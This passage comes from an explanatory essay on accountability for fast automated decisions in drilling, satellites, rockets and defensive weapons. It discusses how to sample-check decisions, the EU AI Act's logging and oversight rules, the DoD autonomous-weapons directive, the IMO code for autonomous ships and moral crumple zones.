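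If the reviewers find one error in a sample of 3,000, they can support only an error rate below about 1 in 630. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 despite that error, they would have needed a sample of about 4,750. They should choose the sample size beforehand, because stopping whenever the figures look good will make the system appear safer than it is. If the reviewers notice only half of the errors, a sample of 3,000 with no errors found supports only a rate below 1 in 500.

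Even an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 would allow about 200 wrong maneuvers in six months. Sampling cannot rule out much rarer errors. To support an error rate below one in a million, reviewers would need to check about 3 million decisions and find no errors, and that is more than 14 times as many decisions as Starlink made in that period. SpaceX reported 22 cases in those six months in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended. If all of them were among the recorded maneuvers, a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 27% chance of including at least one.

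The calculation also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the sample. A sample taken in calm months will miss a fault that appears only during a solar storm. When a storm arrives, hundreds of satellites may make the same mistake within hours, a number that would amount to about one a day if spread over half a year. Reviewers who rely on the same tracking data that misled the satellite will approve its mistake.

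Companies can cover some of these gaps by adding a selected sample to the random one. Reviewers might also check the 500 decisions with the highest remaining risk, the latest action or the largest disagreement between data sources, which would bring the total to about 290 hours. The random sample is still necessary because selecting cases catches only the kinds of problems someone thought to look for. Where events are rare, as with emergency disconnections and destroyed rockets, investigators can examine every one.

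### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under this rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let suppliers and users monitor the system. The rule prescribes the contents of an entry only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Suppliers of other high-risk systems could probably comply without recording the options a system rejected or the scores it gave them.

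The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", but Article 14 sets no limit on how long stopping may take. It requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm the identification, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

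A stop button would help little on a drifting rig, which has no safe state to halt in. The article leaves some room for such cases, since it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and lets the measures vary with risk, context and degree of autonomy. A supplier could argue that limits approved in advance are the appropriate measure for a hazard that develops within seconds. But the words "while they are in use" make it doubtful that such limits alone would be enough for a slower system.

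None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days before 2 August 2026, the date on which the August article in The Space Review wrongly says they took full effect. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies need to show that they comply were not ready.

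Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. Cooley reads the exemption as covering further units of the same model, so industrial equipment that lasts for decades could stay exempt for a long time. Frequent updates might end the exemption, but someone would have to decide which of, say, 300 software changes on a rig was significant.

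### Whether drilling and satellite systems are covered

Much of the automation on rigs, satellites and rockets probably isn't AI under the EU AI Act. The definition that accompanies the act's *Article 12* covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and the act's introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The disconnect sequence and the rocket's destruct computer fit that exclusion. But a system may count as AI without using machine learning. The 2026 amendment lists expert systems and systems based on search and optimization as types of AI, so NORCE's planning program, which looks for the quickest sequence of drilling actions, might qualify.

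An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU's listed product laws, or a safety component of one. The product must also need an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, confirms that the list of laws is closed. The list includes the machinery law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), but that law excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery on board. This rules out equipment on floating rigs, at least by this route, though drilling machinery on a fixed platform might be covered. Even for machinery that the law covers, the July amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

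Where the rules do apply, they can cover software not sold as safety equipment. An AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and the European Commission includes timing and latency errors among possible failures. One of its examples is software that adjusts a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently, which counts if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, software intended only to make drilling faster would count if a malfunction could let gas into the well.

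The other route is critical infrastructure. Under the draft conditions summarized in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the AI must be a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The organization using it must also be officially designated as critical, so the same software may be high-risk in one company and not in another.

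The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives no examples from drilling or satellites. An article on the legal site Mondaq interprets the energy category to include "upstream operations", which would cover drilling. The article predates the draft guidelines, and its interpretation seems doubtful because the EU AI Act refers to the supply of gas, not its extraction. For digital infrastructure, the act's *Recital 55* refers to a list in another EU law, which treats space as a separate sector. Collision avoidance therefore does not obviously qualify as digital infrastructure, although a satellite internet company might count as a telecommunications network provider.

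The draft clearly covers power grids, but it makes a questionable distinction between two uses of AI. It treats AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown as high-risk, but not AI that warns a control room of a coming outage, because the latter is one precaution among several and a person decides what to do. But an operator with about a minute to respond may have no time to question the warning, so it could determine the decision in practice.

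The act also applies to suppliers outside the EU that sell AI systems in the EU (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). This does little to bring the automated wells described earlier under the act, because they are off Norway, Guyana, Brazil and the United States.

### Weapons that defend against fast attacks

The AI Act does not cover purely military systems. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a person in the loop. The directive calls for appropriate human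 judgment over the use of force and requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from that review. According to DefenseScoop (2023), they include operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and the people in them. A saturation attack uses too many weapons at once for people to deal with one by one. The exemptions also cover weapons that defend crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones and robotic vehicles. The targets must be equipment, not people. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it would make lethal robots easier to develop.

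Under these exemptions, supervision cannot include a veto over every shot. If a ship's gun has four seconds to stop an incoming missile, its operator cannot assess each target, but can turn the gun on when an attack is likely and off if it starts firing at the wrong things. The operator authorizes the first few shots in advance and is on the loop for the rest.

The exemptions suit ships and bases better than satellites. According to text published by the Department of Defense, the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. The June article in The Space Review raises the question of who would hold authority if Jackal, a maneuverable spacecraft made by True Anomaly, autonomously approached another country's satellite. If the spacecraft is unarmed, the directive does not apply, although the approach alone could cause a crisis. The directive also does not cover the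 software that allocates satellite bandwidth. An armed satellite defending itself might qualify for the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, if the department counts a satellite as one.

The June proposal would have the Space Force write down which thresholds allow a satellite to decide alone and who in the chain of command answers for a mistake. A doctrine document from April 2025 covers warfare in orbit but not this division of authority. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive, since replaced, offers a partial precedent. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the directive barred those on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets if they lost contact. A similar rule could let a satellite that has lost contact move out of danger but not attack.

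Space-based interceptors leave even less time. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, is to include them, with a demonstration due by 2028. Some would have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors take 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the nearest interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it. That leaves 25 seconds for a decision, or 5 if the interceptor needs 130 seconds. In 25 seconds, one trained officer could say yes or no but could not consult anyone.

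Supporters of automatic launch can argue that one missed nuclear warhead would do far more harm than many wasted interceptors. But an interceptor launched on a false alarm could destroy another country's civilian rocket. The same interceptors might also be able to attack satellites, so another government could mistake a defensive launch for the start of an attack. The August author adds that automatic cueing makes American intentions hard to reconstruct, even for Americans. One compromise would be to keep automatic launch switched off and let a national leader authorize it for a few hours over a defined area. The leader would then have time to consider the decision, but would have to base it on a forecast of those hours.

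It is also unclear whether such interceptors would need the senior review. The 2012 version limited its exemption to "local defense", which hardly describes an interception above another country. The department may settle this when it next revises the directive. Just Security reported in August 2026 that an update was pending and that people still use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

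### A responsible master for every ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its member states have agreed that every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its degree of automation. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Under a timetable agreed in 2025, the IMO was to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026. A mandatory version is to follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, so the code does not yet bind shipowners.

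It is easy to identify who answers for a ship with a master ashore, but whether that person has any control depends on the radio link and the time available. If a ship's collision avoidance fails 20 seconds before an impact and the link takes 30 seconds to restore, the master ashore is still formally responsible but can do nothing.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The blame protects the technology and the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open while a light on the panel suggested that it had closed. In another, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched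 itself off, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. Public accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' mistakes.

American rules leave the disconnect sequence to a driller, who could easily be blamed for reacting late to a drive-off that nobody could have diagnosed in time. Investigators might report only that the driller pressed the button late. The 737 MAX pilots faced similar criticism.

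The person blamed for an accident sometimes did have some control over it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The NTSB found that the safety operator had been looking at a phone, and it also criticized Uber's safety management. An attentive driver could probably have braked in time, since the average driver in the simulator experiments responded in about half that time. But Uber had assigned one person to a monotonous job in which attention predictably fades. Uber arguably had more control over the outcome than the operator did, but prosecutors did not charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

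### Designers, operators and rule-setters

There is a good case for holding designers responsible, because they know the machine best and one design change can protect every user. Designers reply that they cannot control how customers use the machine. This is a fair defense if a rig owner ignores a written limit, but it doesn't excuse a design that works only if people respond faster than most people can.

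The company that operates a system chooses where to use it and how many people watch it, and it usually earns the profit. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company involved in the Überlingen collision, because the company had tolerated a single controller handling the traffic at night while a colleague rested. The controller made the immediate mistake, but the managers had arranged the work so that nobody else was there to catch it.

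Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a rocket must compensate for damage on the ground even if everybody involved acted carefully, so victims don't have to reconstruct what the destruct computer calculated. For collisions in orbit, the same treaty requires proof of fault, so decision records could determine which country pays when two automated satellites collide. Since good records would help only careful operators, careless ones have a reason to keep poor records, which is a strong argument for making good records compulsory.

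Critics object that liability without fault discourages useful technology and doesn't show what went wrong. Insurance can spread the cost, and higher premiums for unsafe systems give companies some reason to improve them. But engineers can't learn from compensation alone whether the threshold, the data or the software needs correcting, so an investigation is still necessary.

When a machine merely applies a limit, the people who approved that limit perhaps have the most direct responsibility. Former officials writing in War on the Rocks make a similar point about weapons. They would drop the language of loops, because it suggests constant supervision that even conventional weapons don't receive, and emphasize the judgment of the people who authorize a weapon's use. The August article in The Space Review proposes giving a named authority the legal power, established beforehand, to order or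 override an allocation of satellite services in a declared emergency. That authority would answer for the decision.

A named authority can become a moral crumple zone too. An officer who signs 300 pages of rules on the day they take effect has no more real control than a driller who gets the alarm too late. To meet the tracing condition, the signatory needs time to study the rules, access to the test results and the power to refuse. The organization should record what it told the signatory about known weaknesses, so that investigators can judge the approval as well as the machine's decision.

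Learned systems raise a further difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine's behavior comes from training and neither its makers nor its users could have predicted what it did, it seems unfair to blame any of them. One reply is that somebody decided to use an unpredictable machine where it could do harm, and can be held responsible for that decision. This reply works well if tests had already shown strange behavior or nobody ran any, but less well if a careful company tested the system thoroughly and it still failed in a way no one could have foreseen. That company can reasonably owe the victims compensation without deserving blame.

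When several parties are involved, each can blame another. A contract can reduce this problem by specifying in advance who is responsible for each kind of failure that a decision record might show.

| What the record shows | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The data were wrong or overconfident | The data supplier, or the operator if it knew of the weakness |
| The software did not follow its rules | The designer |
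| The software followed a badly chosen limit | The person who approved the limit |
| The system was working outside the conditions it was approved for | The operating company |
| A person had enough time and information but did not act | That person |

For the last row, investigators need a log of the machine's behavior and a record of when the alert reached the person, what the display showed and how many seconds remained.
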